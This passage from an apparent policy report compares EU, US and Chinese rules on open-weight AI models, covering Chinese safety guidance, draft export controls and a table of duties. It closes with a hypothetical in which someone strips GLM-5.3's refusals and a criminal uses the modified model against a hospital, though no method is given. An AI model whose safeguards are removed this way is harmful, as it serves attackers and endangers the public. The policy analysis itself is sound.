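The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped write, summarises what model developers and open-source communities should do under the guidance: agree on shared rules, tell users when they download a model about the risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (The summary names version 2.0 of the guidance but cites the 2026 document.) These are mainly duties to inform, so their effect depends on users reading the terms. Xu and colleagues found that such terms soon disappear from the records of derivatives.

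The guidance gives companies the main responsibility for safety from design to retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies should be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. An official at a research institute described a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Another official, Wang Zhiwei, admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

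The guidance is not law, but in an interview republished as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. It therefore probably carries more weight than a voluntary code would in a country where regulators seldom intervene. China's internet regulator also runs recurring enforcement campaigns against unwanted online content, and the newsletter chinapolicy reports that these now extend to open-source communities. A draft technical standard for model platforms is also under review, and its drafters include Alibaba Cloud, the company behind the platform ModelScope.

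China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, would add a legal check before some releases. They list 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, app or API. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simplified licence. ChinaTalk reported that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

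Under these terms, the published weights of GLM-5.3 would presumably be exempt, but a successor that used a listed technology might need a licence before Z.ai could publish it worldwide. A licence requirement would give the government a chance to examine that model before its release. The draft would not affect copies and derivatives of models already public.

### Who must look, and what they must do with what they find

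| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must look | The provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission may also test it | Nobody. CAISI tests models by choice | Companies, under guidance that is not binding. Regulators may make spot checks |
| What they must do with what they find | Reduce the risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office | Nothing specific to open weights. CAISI publishes assessments | Deal with the problem and tell users about risks |
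| Who can stop distribution | The Commission can send the provider a request, backed by fines | The government has used export controls against closed models | Regulators can press Chinese companies. Draft export rules would require some licences before release |
| Duties of people who make derivatives | None as providers, unless they use more than a third of the original computing | None specific to derivatives | To respect prohibited uses |

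Suppose someone in Brazil removes GLM-5.3's refusals and uploads the modified model to Hugging Face, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital in Spain. If GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, Z.ai must report the incident to the AI Office once it learns that its model was involved. It may learn this only if Spanish investigators look for a model and tell Z.ai what they find. The uploader used too little computing to count as a provider. Chinese regulators could press Z.ai to act, but Z.ai no longer controls the file. CAISI could test the modified model and publish the results, but Hugging Face could still leave the model online.

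The AI Office could pass Z.ai's report to the Spanish authorities. But the law that required the report would not require Z.ai to warn Hugging Face, the other hosts or the maintainers of the software whose flaw the attacker used, so Z.ai would have to warn them on its own initiative.
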